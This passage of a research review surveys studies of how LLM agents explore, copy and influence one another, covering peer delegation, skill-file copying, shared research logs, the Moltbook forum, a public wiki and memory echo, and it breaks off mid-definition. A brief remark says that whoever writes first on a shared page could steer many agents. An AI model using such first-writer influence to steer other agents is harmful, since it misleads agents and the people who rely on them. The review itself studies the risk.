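A real team would have to find out which members are experts by trying them. In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (Choi, Li and colleagues, 2026), an agent delegates each of 50 arithmetic questions in turn to one of two peers. One peer is right 60% of the time and the other 50%, and the agent sees both peers' records so far before each choice.

Early results don't reliably show which peer is better. If one peer succeeds 60% of the time and the other 50%, an agent that tries each once has a 20% chance of seeing the better one fail and the worse one succeed. Even after 25 tries each, the better peer would be ahead only about 72% of the time. A sensible agent therefore keeps testing both for a while. But in 30 runs per model, Qwen2.5-7B, GPT-4 and GPT-5 usually settled on one peer within a few rounds and stayed with it, often the worse one. A standard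 algorithm that adds a bonus for less-tested options mostly chose the better peer and still checked the other.

In a mixed team answering hard science questions, GPT-5 consulted the much weaker Qwen2.5-7B in 294 of 297 interactions. Agents seem to have less trouble reading a peer's track record than collecting one. In *Epistemic Context Learning* (2026), most models could name the most reliable peer more than 90% of the time on MMLU-Pro when given a history of past interactions.

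Choi and colleagues therefore let an algorithm choose the peer, again with a bonus for uncertainty. In *Peer Memory Changes Who LLM Agents Consult*, Chu, Joseph and colleagues (2026) tested the method with six agents, two of which held useful passages for each question. With Qwen3-32B, answers scored 0.293 out of 1 when the algorithm chose the peer, 0.273 when the choice was random, and 0.252 when the model chose for itself. With Gemma-4-31B, the differences were much smaller, and the model's own choices were slightly better than random ones.

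Agents consulted a peer that held useful passages 4 to 5 percentage points more often when the algorithm kept its records from earlier questions, but Chu and colleagues detected no gain in accuracy. When agents read a peer's answer that differed from their own, they adopted it only 27% of the time with Qwen and 16% with Gemma. They had little basis for adopting it, because peers sent answers of three or four words and never the passages behind them.

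### News of a peer's success

Sometimes an agent can learn that the situation has changed only from a peer's experience. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, gave 16 agents one job each and a choice of two servers. Server A could process six jobs per round but was down at first, while Server B could process two. When A recovered, the status report was two rounds old and still listed A's capacity as zero.

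When tested on whether they would try A unprompted, Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna made 1,152 decisions and never chose it. This was not unreasonable, since they had not been told that A might recover. Adding a 69-word explanation that A could recover raised the share choosing it to 99% for Haiku and 58% for Luna, but only when the report also listed a separate observation time for each server and labeled the values as delayed. With a more compact report, the share stayed near 1%.

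The researchers then had one agent succeed at A and showed the record of that success to the nine agents that still had jobs to finish. Among agents that had read the explanation, seeing the record raised the share choosing A by 75 percentage points for Haiku and 69 for Luna. Missed deadlines fell from 30% to 19% for Haiku and from 34% to 14% for Luna. Haiku agents without the explanation went from never choosing A to always choosing it. So these agents used information from a peer's experience when the harness delivered it as an explicit record.

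But the agents used this information in the same way at the same time. If all nine agents choose server A, six jobs finish and server B stands idle, whereas sending seven agents to A and two to B would finish eight. In a later test of five models, four sent nearly every request to A and completed about six jobs. The fifth, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, favoured B, the smaller server, and completed 4.9. Sharing the record barely changed how many jobs Haiku and Luna finished in that test, because many of their agents had already chosen A without it.

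Telling Haiku and Luna how many agents were still waiting did not solve the crowding. Giving each agent a different random number, without explaining its purpose, raised the number of completed jobs from 6.0 to 7.4 for GPT-6.1 Sol and from 4.9 to 7.4 for Gemini, but hardly affected Haiku or Luna. The number helped only if it differed between agents. When Ezaki and colleagues gave every agent in a group the same number, Sol completed 5.1 jobs, compared with 7.3 when the numbers differed, even though the overall share of requests to each server was almost the same.

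## Do agents that copy each other's discoveries beat agents that work alone?

In the server experiment, most models sent nearly every request to the same server. This kind of crowding causes another problem when agents search for better solutions over many rounds. An agent that copies a peer's solution doesn't have to search for one, but if every agent copies, no agent finds new solutions to copy.

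### Why copying may not help a group

The anthropologist Alan Rogers described this problem in 1988. Suppose a large group lives in a world where the best option changes every round. An agent that searches always finds the new best option, worth 10 points, but loses 2 points for searching, so it nets 8. An agent that copies a random peer loses no points for copying. It gets 10 points if that peer searched this round and none if the peer's option is out of date.

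Copying earns 9 on average when 90% of the group searches, so more agents have a reason to copy, but it earns only 5 when half the group searches. The group settles where 80% search and both methods earn 8, the same as everyone would earn if copying were impossible.

Copying can still help when agents do it selectively. In 2010, the biologist Luke Rendell and colleagues published the results of a tournament between computer strategies. In each round, a strategy could try out a new behaviour, observe a peer's behaviour, or use one it already knew to earn a reward. The strongest entries relied heavily on copying. One reason is that agents tend to use the best option they know, so the behaviours they display are usually better than ones picked at random.

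### Social advantage at matched cost

Jha, Kleiman-Weiner and Jaques (2026), in *From Solo to Social Learning*, adapted the tournament for language models. They compared agents that could observe one another with an equal number of agents that could not, after both groups had spent the same number of tokens. The count includes the tokens that the original discoverer spent on the search. If J(C) is the average expected reward per agent once a group has spent C tokens in total, the *social advantage at matched cost* is

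ΔJ(C) = J_social(C) − J_solo(C).

Both groups have the same number of agents searching in parallel, so a positive value can't come from extra agents. It also can't come from stopping early, which can inflate reward per token. Jha and colleagues give the example of two students who both score 80% after five hours of study. One, who learned from a friend, stops there, while the other continues to ten hours and scores 82%. Dividing score by hours makes the student who stopped look almost twice as efficient.

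### Ten agents and 25 options

In the first experiment, ten copies of one model played for 100 rounds, all choosing from the same 25 options. Each option had a fixed average payoff that agents could learn only from noisy results. In each round, an agent could look at one peer's previous choice and payoff before making its own choice. It had 4,096 output tokens for both steps and earned nothing if it ran out before choosing. Each agent tried to maximise its own reward.

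Jha and colleagues first used an algorithm with no language model to check that peers' results were useful in this game. The algorithm, like the one in the delegation test, gives a bonus to less-tested options. The social version also uses this rule to decide whether to observe a peer, and which one. Over 100 rounds it earned 25.7 more per agent than the solo version, mainly because it found good options sooner. The algorithm uses no tokens, so this gain shows that peers' results are useful, but not that they justify the tokens a language model uses to get them.

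The table shows how the results of three language models changed when agents could observe peers. The figures after ± are standard errors.

| Change with peers | Qwen3-14B | Ministral-3-14B | GPT-OSS-20B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward per round at matched cost | +0.14 ± 0.33 | +0.37 ± 0.34 | −1.24 ± 0.45 |
| Total reward over 100 rounds | +1.5% | +4.0% | −20.7% |
| Reward per token | −29.6% | −41.8% | −51.9% |

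None of the three models clearly benefited from its peers, and all three earned less reward per token. After correction for multiple comparisons, only GPT-OSS's drop in reward per token is statistically significant.

The experiment could also easily have missed a modest benefit, even one as large as the algorithm's gain of 25.7 in total reward. It had eight runs per condition, and results varied widely between runs. By Jha and colleagues' formula, it could reliably detect only changes above about 65 for Qwen and 87 for Ministral.

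### Good copies, fewer discoveries

When a GPT-OSS agent used a copied option after finding one of its own, the copied option was better 93.2% of the time. But GPT-OSS groups tried far fewer different options than the same number of solo agents, and Qwen groups also tried fewer for much of the game. Once agents could see a good option, they switched to it and largely stopped testing others.

Some agents also spent too long deciding whether to look at a peer. Qwen agents made a choice in 98.1% of rounds when they played alone but only 81.0% when they could observe others.

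Jha and colleagues tried to fix both problems, and applied each fix to the solo agents too. The first fix reserved half of each agent's tokens for choosing an option. This raised by 19.5 percentage points the share of rounds in which Qwen's social agents made a choice. The second blocked observation in a random 15% of turns and made the agent pick an option it had neither tried nor seen. This increased the variety of options GPT-OSS groups used.

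Neither fix gave groups a reliable advantage over solo agents. With reserved tokens, Qwen and Ministral groups did slightly better than solo agents, but GPT-OSS groups still did worse. Forced search raised Ministral's average reward per round by 1.03 for solo agents but only 0.33 for groups, where it more often caused agents to run out of tokens.

Groups that discover fewer options can still earn higher rewards in the short run. In a version with a practically unlimited number of options, groups of each of the three models discovered fewer options than solo agents, yet GPT-OSS groups earned about 0.82 more per round. That gain was uncertain (standard error 0.47) and almost vanished when the payoffs changed every 25 rounds. This fits Rogers's argument, since a group that has stopped searching copes badly when its favourite option loses value.

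### When agents can improve what they copy

In the first experiment, an agent could copy an option but not improve it. The second experiment used *skill files*, written instructions that an agent reads before a task. Five copies of a model began with the same file and had 49 rounds to improve it. In each round, an agent could revise a skill, test one on 100 training examples, copy the skill a peer had just used, or do nothing. Each answer had to meet several requirements that could be checked automatically, and Jha and colleagues measured accuracy on 200 new tasks. They ran six groups per condition for each of two models, GPT-OSS-120B and GLM-5.3-Flash.

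At matched cost, agents that could copy beat solo agents by 0.14 ± 0.35 percentage points with GPT-OSS and 0.98 ± 0.85 with GLM, so copying gave neither model a clear advantage. GLM agents copied in only 8% of rounds, mostly early ones. Averaged over the whole run, they were 1.3 points more accurate than solo agents, but the solo agents had nearly caught up by the end. GPT-OSS agents copied in 36% of rounds and used about a third fewer tokens than solo agents, but were no more accurate. Part of this reduction was automatic, because every new revision had to be tested on 100 examples and a copied skill did not.

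The agents built on one another's work. By the end, 83% of the skills in use in GPT-OSS groups, and 57% in GLM groups, had at some point been revised by one agent, copied by another, and then revised again. But these skills came from few starting points. Jha and colleagues define a *lineage* as all the skills that descend from a single first revision of the original file. When five agents worked alone, their final skills came from an average of 4.83 lineages with GPT-OSS and 5 with GLM, but when they could copy, the averages fell to 1 and 2.33.

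The timing of copying also mattered. In another test, agents had to copy exactly four times, either within the first ten rounds or once in each quarter of the run. GLM agents that spread out their copying finished 2.4 points above those that copied early and 3.0 points above solo agents. About 21% of the early copies were of the unchanged original file, compared with 4% of the spread-out ones, so waiting gave peers time to produce something worth copying. GPT-OSS showed a smaller and uncertain difference in the same direction. These comparisons fixed the number of copies but not the total cost.

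When token use was equal, the clearest gain came from a rule that chose at random between revising the agent's own skill and copying a particular peer's. With GLM, this rule scored 1.6 points higher than an automated solo search. The result is statistically significant on its own, but Jha and colleagues did not correct for the number of comparisons they made. A rule that favoured peers with good records was not clearly better than random choice, perhaps because copying had left the peers with nearly identical skills.

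### Research teams that share by design

Teams built for automated research seem to get more from sharing. *AutoScientists* (Gao, Fang and Zitnik, 2026) describes a system of nine agents that share a record of results, failures and the best program so far. The agents also criticise one another's proposals in a forum before running them. In one task, they modified a program that trains a small language model for five minutes. The score measures how poorly the trained model predicts unseen text, so lower is better. The starting program scored 0.998.

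The team reached 0.9777. Gao and colleagues also ran six agents that could not see one another's work, and the best of these did worse, at 0.9833. Five of the six made the same first improvement within their first two experiments, halving the amount of text the model processes between updates. Gao and colleagues estimate that such duplicates used about a third of the budget.

Because of this duplication, the lineage counts in the skill-file experiment may overstate the number of distinct discoveries. Agents that work alone always make separate first revisions, but those revisions may contain the same idea. So when copying reduces five lineages to one, the group may lose fewer than four distinct discoveries.

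The six isolated agents ran 50 experiments in total and the team ran 71, but this doesn't explain the gap, because the team had reached its best score by about the 45th. A bigger problem with the comparison is that each isolated agent ran only about eight experiments. A single agent that ran 50 experiments reached 0.9790, about as good as the full team, which ended at 0.9777, 0.9780 and 0.9795 in three separate runs. On this task, sharing mostly made up for what the agents lost by splitting the work.

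Access to peers' results alone was not enough. A version of the team with the same shared record and forum, but with fixed groups that Gao and colleagues defined in advance, also ended at 0.9833.

The team did better than a single agent in two other tests. Starting from the program that scored 0.9777, it accepted seven changes in 93 experiments and reached 0.9730, while a single agent found no improvement in 100. Each side had only one run. In the other test, which had three runs on each side, the agents tried to improve a method for predicting how mutations affect the binding of a viral protein. The team's predictions had an average correlation of 0.838 with the measurements, compared with 0.809 for a single agent that ran the same number of experiments. Gao and colleagues did not match the number of tokens, and the team used more.

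### Peers' results or a better memory?

A shared record contains an agent's own earlier work as well as its peers'. If a team does worse without the record, the cause could be losing access to either.

In *AgentRxiv*, an early example, Schmidgall and Moor (2025) built an archive for papers written by AI "laboratories", each a small group of agents. They asked one laboratory to find better ways of prompting GPT-4o mini to solve mathematics problems. When the laboratory read five of its earlier papers before writing each new one, its best method raised accuracy from 70.2% to 78.2%. Without those papers, accuracy stopped improving at 73.8%. The laboratory had written all the papers in the archive, so this gain came from its own earlier output.

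Schmidgall and Moor then ran three laboratories that shared one archive. The laboratories' best method reached 79.8%, but together they wrote 120 papers for $279.60, while the single laboratory had written 40 for $92. Comparing averages is fairer because each laboratory wrote 40 papers. The three sharing laboratories averaged 78.7%, and three further runs of a single laboratory averaged 77.4%, a difference of six or seven problems out of 500.

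Ning, Li and colleagues (2026) ran a more informative set of controls in *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes*. Their agents also tried to improve a program that trains a small language model, under strict limits on size and time. In the main version, ten agents had different specialties, such as architecture or data compression, and read a record of earlier ideas, code changes, scores and failures. The starting score was 1.0810, and lower is better. The last column gives an estimate of the number of different ideas, based on the wording of the proposals.

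| 200 trials in each version | Best score | Improvements | Different ideas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten specialists with a shared record | 1.0731 | 16 | 135 |
| Ten identical agents with a shared record | 1.0745 | 10 | 41 |
| One agent | 1.0754 | 14 | 62 |
| Ten specialists without the record | 1.0774 | 3 | 122 |

Removing the record cut the number of improvements from 16 to 3. But this also took away each agent's own history, because every session started fresh and showed only the current best score. The agents no longer knew that the best program already ran close to the time limit, and 61.5% of trials went over it, compared with 19.0% with the record. One agent working alone did better than ten specialists without a record, so memory probably accounts for much of the benefit.

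Ten identical agents with a shared record also had fewer different ideas than one agent working alone, much like the groups in the 25-option game. Giving the agents different specialties more than tripled the number of ideas, even though the specialists read one another's results.

Ning and colleagues also traced which earlier trial each new one built on. Of 12 successful trials with a parent in the log, 10 built on another specialist's work. With ten specialists, choosing parents at random would give a similar share, about 90%. Such links were just as common in the version without a record (155 of 174), although its agents couldn't read the earlier trials. Tracing where a program came from therefore doesn't necessarily show that its author learned anything from a peer.

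### When agents start to share

*Athanor* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) recorded when a team's members began to use one another's work. Four Claude Opus 5.5 agents had 104 hours to turn a small raw language model into a capable assistant. Each agent could read the others' files and fetch their *checkpoints*, versions of the model saved during training. The team raised the model's average score on six tests from 15.9 to 67.3, just above the 66.5 scored by the developer's own assistant version of it.

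For almost 16 hours, the agents hardly used this access. They read one another's files 37 times but wrote no notes for their teammates and fetched no checkpoints. The operator then told them that the final result would count the team's best submission. One agent fetched a teammate's checkpoint 56 seconds later, and by the end the log contained 57 such transfers.

Methods also spread between agents. One agent noticed that its model often got stuck repeating itself when it always chose the most likely next word, as most of the tests required. The agent changed the training so the model wrote a quarter of its practice answers this way. The model's score rose from 49.7 to 57.3, although the agent had also rebuilt the set of training problems. All four agents had adopted the change within six hours of its first use. One teammate's model rose from 52.2 to 56.5 after 25 more training steps with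 the change.

From hour 21 on, every new best model combined training by several agents. In many cases, an agent averaged the weights of two or more checkpoints, which can improve a model without any agent understanding what the others did. Zhou and colleagues did not run a campaign without sharing, so nobody knows how well four agents working alone would have done.

The agents also converged before they began exchanging notes. Within the first hour, all four chose the same public dataset as their main source, and it supplied 76 to 87% of the public data in each agent's first training mixture. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the prior the four copies share. One agent later trained a new model on different data to add variety, but dropped that model when it scored lower. Groups of identical agents can therefore lack independent discoveries even when they copy little.

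### Why the results differ

The agents in the 25-option game each worked for their own reward, while the research teams worked towards one result. Sharing began suddenly in the Athanor campaign, which suggests that a common goal matters. But self-interest alone doesn't explain why the language models failed to gain from their peers, because the simple algorithm also pursued only its own reward and did gain.

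Who decides when to share, and what gets shared, probably matters more. In the 25-option game, a model had to spend tokens deciding whether to look, and then saw only one peer's latest choice and payoff. Seeing only this draws agents towards options that others already use. The research teams' records also list failures, so agents can see where not to search. The skill-file results also support this, since GLM agents did better when a fixed schedule or a random rule determined when they copied.

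The studies also matched different resources. Jha and colleagues matched tokens, while Gao and colleagues and Ning and colleagues matched or nearly matched the number of experiments without accounting for tokens. Matching experiments is reasonable when they cost far more than the agents' tokens. In the Athanor campaign, for example, the agents' tokens made up only 9% of the total cost of about $11,800. When experiments are cheap, a team that uses many more tokens on discussion could win such a comparison and still be worse value than one agent with a good record of its own work.

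## Do agents on open platforms influence one another?

The research teams described above had a common goal and a record their developers had built for sharing. On an open platform, agents with different owners interact in public, and no experimenter chooses what they read. Researchers usually have only a log of what each agent wrote, so they must infer from it whether one agent's text changed what another wrote next.

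### A forum for agents

Moltbook, which opened in January 2026, is a forum modelled on Reddit. AI agents post, comment and vote there in topical sections called *submolts*, while people can only watch. The agents typically run on OpenClaw, an open-source program that people install on their own computers. According to *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026), a timer wakes the agent, every few hours at first and every 30 minutes from early February. The agent then downloads a checklist from Moltbook's server and works through it, which usually means reading the feed and perhaps writing a comment or a post.

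Each agent also has a persona file, SOUL.md, which sets out its values, tone and limits. OpenClaw adds this file to the agent's instructions at the start of every session, so it is part of the agent's prior rather than something the agent learned on the platform.

Owners can also tell an agent what to post. In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) tried to detect this from the gaps between posts, which should be regular when an agent posts on a timer and irregular when a person prompts it. Among 7,807 accounts with at least three posts, 26.5% had fairly regular gaps, 36.8% had very irregular ones, and the rest fell in between. Li also looked for the first post on each of six widely noticed themes, such as machine consciousness and a joke religion about crustaceans. None of these posts came from an account with clearly regular timing, although two came from accounts with too few posts to classify.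 Four accounts, which Li attributes to one operator, wrote 32% of all comments in the sample.

Timing is a weak guide to whether a person is behind an account, though. Zerhoudi and colleagues examined the 100 most active accounts that were still running at the end of their 40-day sample. Timing was irregular for 99 of them, yet many typically left less than a minute between actions, which points to scripts rather than people. The share of Moltbook that people wrote or directed is therefore uncertain, and some apparent influence between agents may be the result of their owners' decisions.

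### Three tests for influence

In *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, Li, Li and Zhou (2026) looked for lasting influence in 290,251 posts made on Moltbook between its launch and 8 February. They converted each post into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measured the similarity of two posts by the cosine of the angle between their embeddings. The cosine is 1 when both embeddings point in the same direction and much lower for unrelated posts.

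The first test measures *drift*. For every agent with at least ten posts, they averaged the embeddings of the earlier half and of the later half, and computed

drift = 1 − cos(early average, late average).

Drift was generally modest, and agents that posted more drifted less. Agents did not drift in a common direction, and they moved away from the platform's average post about as often as towards it.

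Part of the difference in drift between busy and quiet agents comes from sample size. Suppose an agent never changes its subjects, and any two of its posts have an average similarity of 0.4. With five posts in each half, its expected drift is still about 0.23, because small samples differ by chance. With 50 posts in each half, it is about 0.03. Li, Li and Zhou mention that small samples may matter, but their drift measure has no baseline to correct for this, so it doesn't show that busier agents change less.

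The second test measures whether agents move towards the kind of post that earned them votes. Li, Li and Zhou split each agent's history into consecutive windows of, for example, ten posts. Within a window, they averaged the 30% of posts with the highest scores and the 30% with the lowest, then checked how close the next window came to each. With distance defined as 1 minus the cosine, the measure is

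net progress = change in distance from low-scoring posts − change in distance from high-scoring posts.

If an agent's distance from its popular posts falls from 0.30 to 0.25, and its distance from its unpopular ones rises from 0.30 to 0.34, its net progress is 0.05 + 0.04 = 0.09. The baseline was the same calculation with the scores shuffled among the posts in each window. The real and shuffled results were almost identical, and both centred on zero.

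The third test measured whether agents' posts became more similar to posts they had commented on. Li, Li and Zhou compared each of those posts with about 20 posts the agent wrote before commenting and 20 it wrote afterwards. Similarity could rise just because everyone was discussing the same news, so the baseline used random posts from the same day that the agent had not commented on. The average change in similarity was again about zero, and the results largely overlapped with the baseline. Li, Li and Zhou conclude that agents interact without influencing one another, and that the topics they write about seem to come from the underlying model or the initial prompt.

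### What the tests could have missed

Agents can respond only to feedback they see, and they may have seen little on Moltbook. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that over 40 days, 53.9% of posts received no upvotes. Many windows in the second test therefore probably contained ties, which would make the choice of "popular" posts partly arbitrary. Moltbook's checklist also had no step for checking replies to one's own posts until about 1 March, three weeks after the data for the three tests end. In 91.4% of threads with comments, the author of the original post never commented.

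The comment test has a similar problem, because by the time an agent has written 20 more posts, the post it commented on may have left its context. Zerhoudi and colleagues describe Moltbook agents as having no persistent memory between sessions. But in *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks*, Wilson, Dang and colleagues (2026) ran OpenClaw agents in one continuing session, and the program summarized older material once the context was full. What an agent could still see in its context probably depended on its owner's settings, which the public log doesn't show. The test also leaves out the comment itself, the text most likely to reflect the post the agent had just read.

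Embeddings of whole posts mainly capture subject matter, so two posts about the number of zeros at the end of 100! would probably have very similar embeddings even if one gave the answer 20 and the other 24. An agent could also pick up a useful method on Moltbook and apply it only in private work for its owner, which would leave no trace in its posts.

Even if agents ignore one another, they may not be learning from their own earlier posts. An agent that rereads the same persona file every session may return to the same subjects without remembering that it has covered them. Wilson and colleagues tested how much such files matter by running 13 agents on Moltbook for a week, with about 400 sessions each. Five agents used the same model and differed only in their persona file, SOUL.md. The average length of their posts and comments ranged from 9 words, for a persona designed to speak rarely,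 to 261 words, for one designed to explain things. Among agents with the default persona but different models, the average ranged from 92 to 216 words.

The researchers varied the operating rules and memory of four other agents. Wiping an agent's memory every session was associated with shorter posts under one set of rules and slightly longer posts under the other. These results fit the idea that a fixed prompt keeps agents distinct, but each setting had only one agent. Each scheduled prompt also reminded the persona agents to follow their file, and Wilson and colleagues did not measure whether agents kept writing about the same subjects.

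### Communities that change while their members don't

Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Attraction, Not Adaptation*, studied 3.1 million posts on Moltbook over 100 days. On average, posts within the 42 submolts they studied became more alike, although in eight submolts they clearly became less alike. The platform as a whole became more varied.

A community's posts can grow more alike even if its agents don't adapt to one another. Agents active in at least 10 of the 18 weeks did not become more similar to one another. Newcomers' first posts were already closer to the submolt they had joined (average similarity 0.47) than to another picked at random (0.34). Agents whose posts fitted in also stayed slightly longer, for 3.7 weeks compared with 3.4. The researchers conclude that communities attract and keep similar agents rather than changing them.

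This supports the finding that agents rarely change over time, but a first post can't show what an agent was like before it arrived. An agent that read a submolt and immediately copied its style would look the same as one that chose the submolt because the style already suited it. Some of the match must also come from the topic, since a post in a cybersecurity submolt is likely to be about cybersecurity.

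Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026) did report signs of influence in *MoltNet*. They compared agents' posts with their public profiles before and after each agent's most upvoted post. For 71% of 9,214 agents, the posts matched the profile less closely afterwards, which the researchers interpret as a response to the upvotes. However, the match also weakened over time, from 0.509 on an agent's first day to 0.476 over its first week. Splitting each agent's history at a random post would have shown how much of the decline to expect regardless of upvotes.

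Their results on hostility are more suggestive of influence. When a post was hostile towards another agent, 13.7% of the comments under it were hostile, compared with 3.6% under other posts. A divisive subject could explain the hostility in both the posts and the comments, but the commenting agents were at least responding to text that was probably still in their context.

*The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (Holtz, 2026) reports that 34.1% of messages in the platform's first three and a half days were exact duplicates. Several of the most repeated messages promoted cryptocurrencies, and one operator could have posted these from many accounts. *MoltGraph* (2026) reports that when three particular accounts commented in one submolt, other agents added comments afterwards 97% of the time. This may only mean that the three accounts commented on busy posts, since there is no comparison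 with similar posts on which they did not comment.

Agents responded more clearly to changes in the platform's own instructions. Around 1 March, Moltbook rewrote its checklist and added a line against posting just because some time had passed. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that daily posts then fell by 48%, though some of that fall might have happened anyway, because posts had surged only days earlier after a different rule change. The agents therefore did respond to text in their context, but they seem to have given much more weight to a checklist they were told to execute than to a peer's post.

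### Copying on a public wiki

*Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild* (De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia, 2026) studies a very different population. In June 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on timed series of questions used a small public wiki to leave one another questions and answers. Each agent typically lasted an hour or two and remembered nothing afterwards. The main analysis covers 1,201 usernames, roughly one per agent. The wiki's records show what each agent could have read before it wrote, which was mainly the page it was editing and a feed of the latest edits.

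De Marzo and colleagues studied where agents wrote, what they called themselves and how they worded their notes. In all three cases, the probability that an agent chose an option was close to that option's share of what the agent could see. If 20% of recent usernames contained "Scout", about 20% of newcomers put "Scout" in theirs. Older text had much less effect. When the researchers predicted a newcomer's name from the previous 60 names, the most recent 30 had a weight of 0.83 and the 30 before those had a weight of 0.19.

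They also compared the influence of peers with that of an agent's own earlier wording, using cases where the agent had used one form before but most of the text on the page used another. The agent followed the page 77% of the time for near-synonyms such as "deadline" and "horizon", and about half the time for terms coined on the wiki and for habits such as capitalisation. So agents did not generally favour their own wording over their peers', even within a single run.

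### Three models of copying

De Marzo and colleagues built a small model for each choice. None of them includes any judgement about whether an option is good.

In the first model, an agent that moves to a new page creates one with probability 0.26, the rate in the data. Otherwise, it picks one of the last 100 lines of the feed at random and writes on the page listed there. A page that fills 20 of those lines is therefore chosen with probability 0.74 × 0.2, or about 15%. Every edit puts the page back at the top of the feed, so a few pages become crowded even though they are no better than the rest. The model predicts that 2.8% of pages will attract at least 20 agents, and the real figure was 3.1%.

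The second model builds each username from three pieces. An agent invents each piece with probability ε and otherwise copies it from one of the last 30 names. With ε = 0.07, the model produces 252 different pieces, compared with 256 in the data. The researchers chose ε partly to reproduce that number (1,201 × 3 × 0.07 is about 252), so this match is not independent evidence. The model also comes close to the full distribution of common and rare pieces, which is more informative.

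The third model covers 17 pairs of competing forms, such as "R4" and "#4" for the fourth round of a test. If ρ is the share of form A among the uses already on the page, an agent writes A with probability

P(A) = μ_A + (1 − μ_A − μ_B) × ρ.

The *floor* μ_A is the probability that an agent writes A when the page contains only B, and μ_B is the probability that it writes B when the page contains only A. The floors represent the agent's prior, and the rest of the formula represents copying. The researchers fitted two floors for every pair, so this model is more flexible than the other two, which have one parameter each. On average, the two floors summed to 0.09 for coined terms, 0.23 for near-synonyms and 0.28 for typographic habits.

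A good fit doesn't prove that the agents copied without judging. Agents with the same task had good reason to work on the same page, and their edits would have filled the feed with that page. The agents probably had similar priors, so some would have picked names like "Research Helper" without seeing other agents use them. The popular parts of names changed from day to day, which a fixed prior can't explain, but the mix of tasks may have changed as well. The records cover only what each agent was exposed to, not what it read. Separating these causes would require an experiment that randomly changed the text agents could see.

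### How long an early writer's influence lasts

The third model can be used to estimate the influence of the first writer on a page. Suppose the first writer uses form A, the two floors are equal, and every later agent responds to all the earlier uses on the page. A's expected share after 20 uses is then 89% with the average floors for coined terms and 74% with those for typographic habits. If agents ignored the page, it would be about 53%. First writers therefore have the most influence over coined terms, for which agents have little prior preference.

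Two differences between the settings help reconcile the wiki and Moltbook results. Moltbook agents reload their personas every session, whereas wiki agents had to invent even their names. Moltbook agents also had no joint task, while the wiki agents had a practical reason to use shared pages and terms, because their notes were useful only if others could find and understand them.

The studies also measured different things. De Marzo and colleagues compared each choice with the text visible at that moment, while Li, Li and Zhou looked for a change of subject across the next 20 posts. An agent that copied a thread's wording in its comment could still show no influence on the second measure. Even on the wiki, names that had dropped out of the recent feed had little effect, so immediate but short-lived copying would produce roughly the Moltbook result.

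An early writer's influence therefore depends on how long the text stays where new agents will read it. Wiki pages typically remained up for about 15 days, so one note could reach many successive groups of agents. De Marzo and colleagues warn that anyone who writes first could steer such a population without access to the models or their prompts. They studied names, page choices and wording, but did not test whether agents would accept a false answer as readily as a new abbreviation.

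On Moltbook, the most influential accounts changed from day to day, but agents repeatedly received the platform's instruction files. Li found that 17.2% of posts in the first days used the phrase "my human" or similar language about the agent's owner. Moltbook had suggested in its instructions that agents share something they had "helped your human with today", although observers had treated the phrase "my human" as a custom that agents developed among themselves.

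## How can stored memory make one claim look like many?

A wiki page can carry one agent's text to many later agents. An agent's own memory also carries text forward, but usually to the same agent. The agent writes a conclusion to memory, the harness retrieves it for a later task, and the agent restates it in its new output. If the harness saves that output too, the memory holds two records of one conclusion. An error that might otherwise disappear when a conversation ends can return in any later task if the harness stores it.

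### One note, five records

Suppose an agent is comparing repair firms and misreads a log in which Firm X takes nine days to answer urgent calls. It saves the note "Firm X answers urgent calls within one day". The next day it retrieves the note to write a shortlist and saves "Firm X meets the one-day requirement". Over the next three tasks, it records that the firm suits emergency work, that the firm responds faster than its rivals, and that earlier reviews agree about its speed. The memory now has five records that seem to confirm each other, but all of them depend on the same misreading.

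When several records come from a single source, a reader who treats them as independent will be far too confident in the claim. Suppose each record is twice as likely when the claim is true as when it is false, and the odds start even. Five independent records would raise the probability of the claim to 32/33, or 97%. Five records from a single source should count as one, which raises it only to 2/3, or 67%.

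The records also take up retrieval slots. If the harness retrieves five records per task and someone adds a correction, the agent may see the correction beside four restatements of the mistake, or may not see it at all.

### Repetition that survives a correction

Li, Yao and colleagues (2026) measured this crowding in *Memory Echo in Single-Agent Long-Term Memory*. They define *Memory Echo* as the extra exposure in retrieval that an old claim gains from repeated processing without new independent evidence. For each of 190 questions, they put a wrong answer in the memory and created three histories. In the first, the record just stayed in memory. In the second, the harness retrieved the record six times and saved nothing. In the third, it also saved a restatement after each retrieval. They then added the same verified correction to all three histories and ran 30 queries that saved nothing.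 Finally, DeepSeek V4 Flash answered the question.

They repeated this with four memory designs: A-MEM, which links related notes; Mem0, which searches and updates stored memories; LangMem, which can consolidate memories in the background; and Chain-of-Memory. The ranges in the table cover all four.

| | Saved once | Retrieved six times | Retrieved and restated six times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Echo density before the correction | 0.39–0.40 | 0.39–0.40 | 0.93 |
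| Old answer given after the correction | 0% | 0% | 20–23% |
| Right answer given after the correction | 98% | 98% | 64–68% |

*Echo density* is roughly the old claim's share of the retrieved list, with higher ranks counting more. A record at rank r has weight 1/log₂(r + 1), and the measure reduces this weight if the record's meaning has changed from the original. If the old claim comes first among four records, its density is 1/(1 + 0.63 + 0.50 + 0.43), or 0.39.

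Reading the record had no effect, so the damage came from saving the restatements. In the third history, the density stayed between 0.65 and 0.69 throughout the 30 queries after the correction, which is about what it would be if the correction came first and restatements filled the other four places. The lack of decline is unsurprising because nothing in the memory changed during those queries, but it means that an echo won't fade just because the agent stops adding to it.

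The benchmark probably makes crowding easier than it would be in practice. Its restatements repeated the question word for word, which makes them easy to retrieve, and many competing records were filler. Three of the four designs produced identical density figures after the restatements, so they are closer to one test than to three. On the other hand, some of the planted answers made no sense, such as "Pomodoro technique" for a question about whether someone was religious. Agents may adopt plausible mistakes more often than answers like these.

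### When an agent grades its own memories

Many agents store a score with each record and rely more on records with high scores. Without an answer key, the agent often assigns the score itself. Asadolahi, Amini and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents*, studied what happens when those scores are too high.

Let U be 1 if a stored answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, let r be the agent's grade, and let b = r − U be the grading error. If n is the number of times the agent reuses the record, the *Echo Gap* exists when

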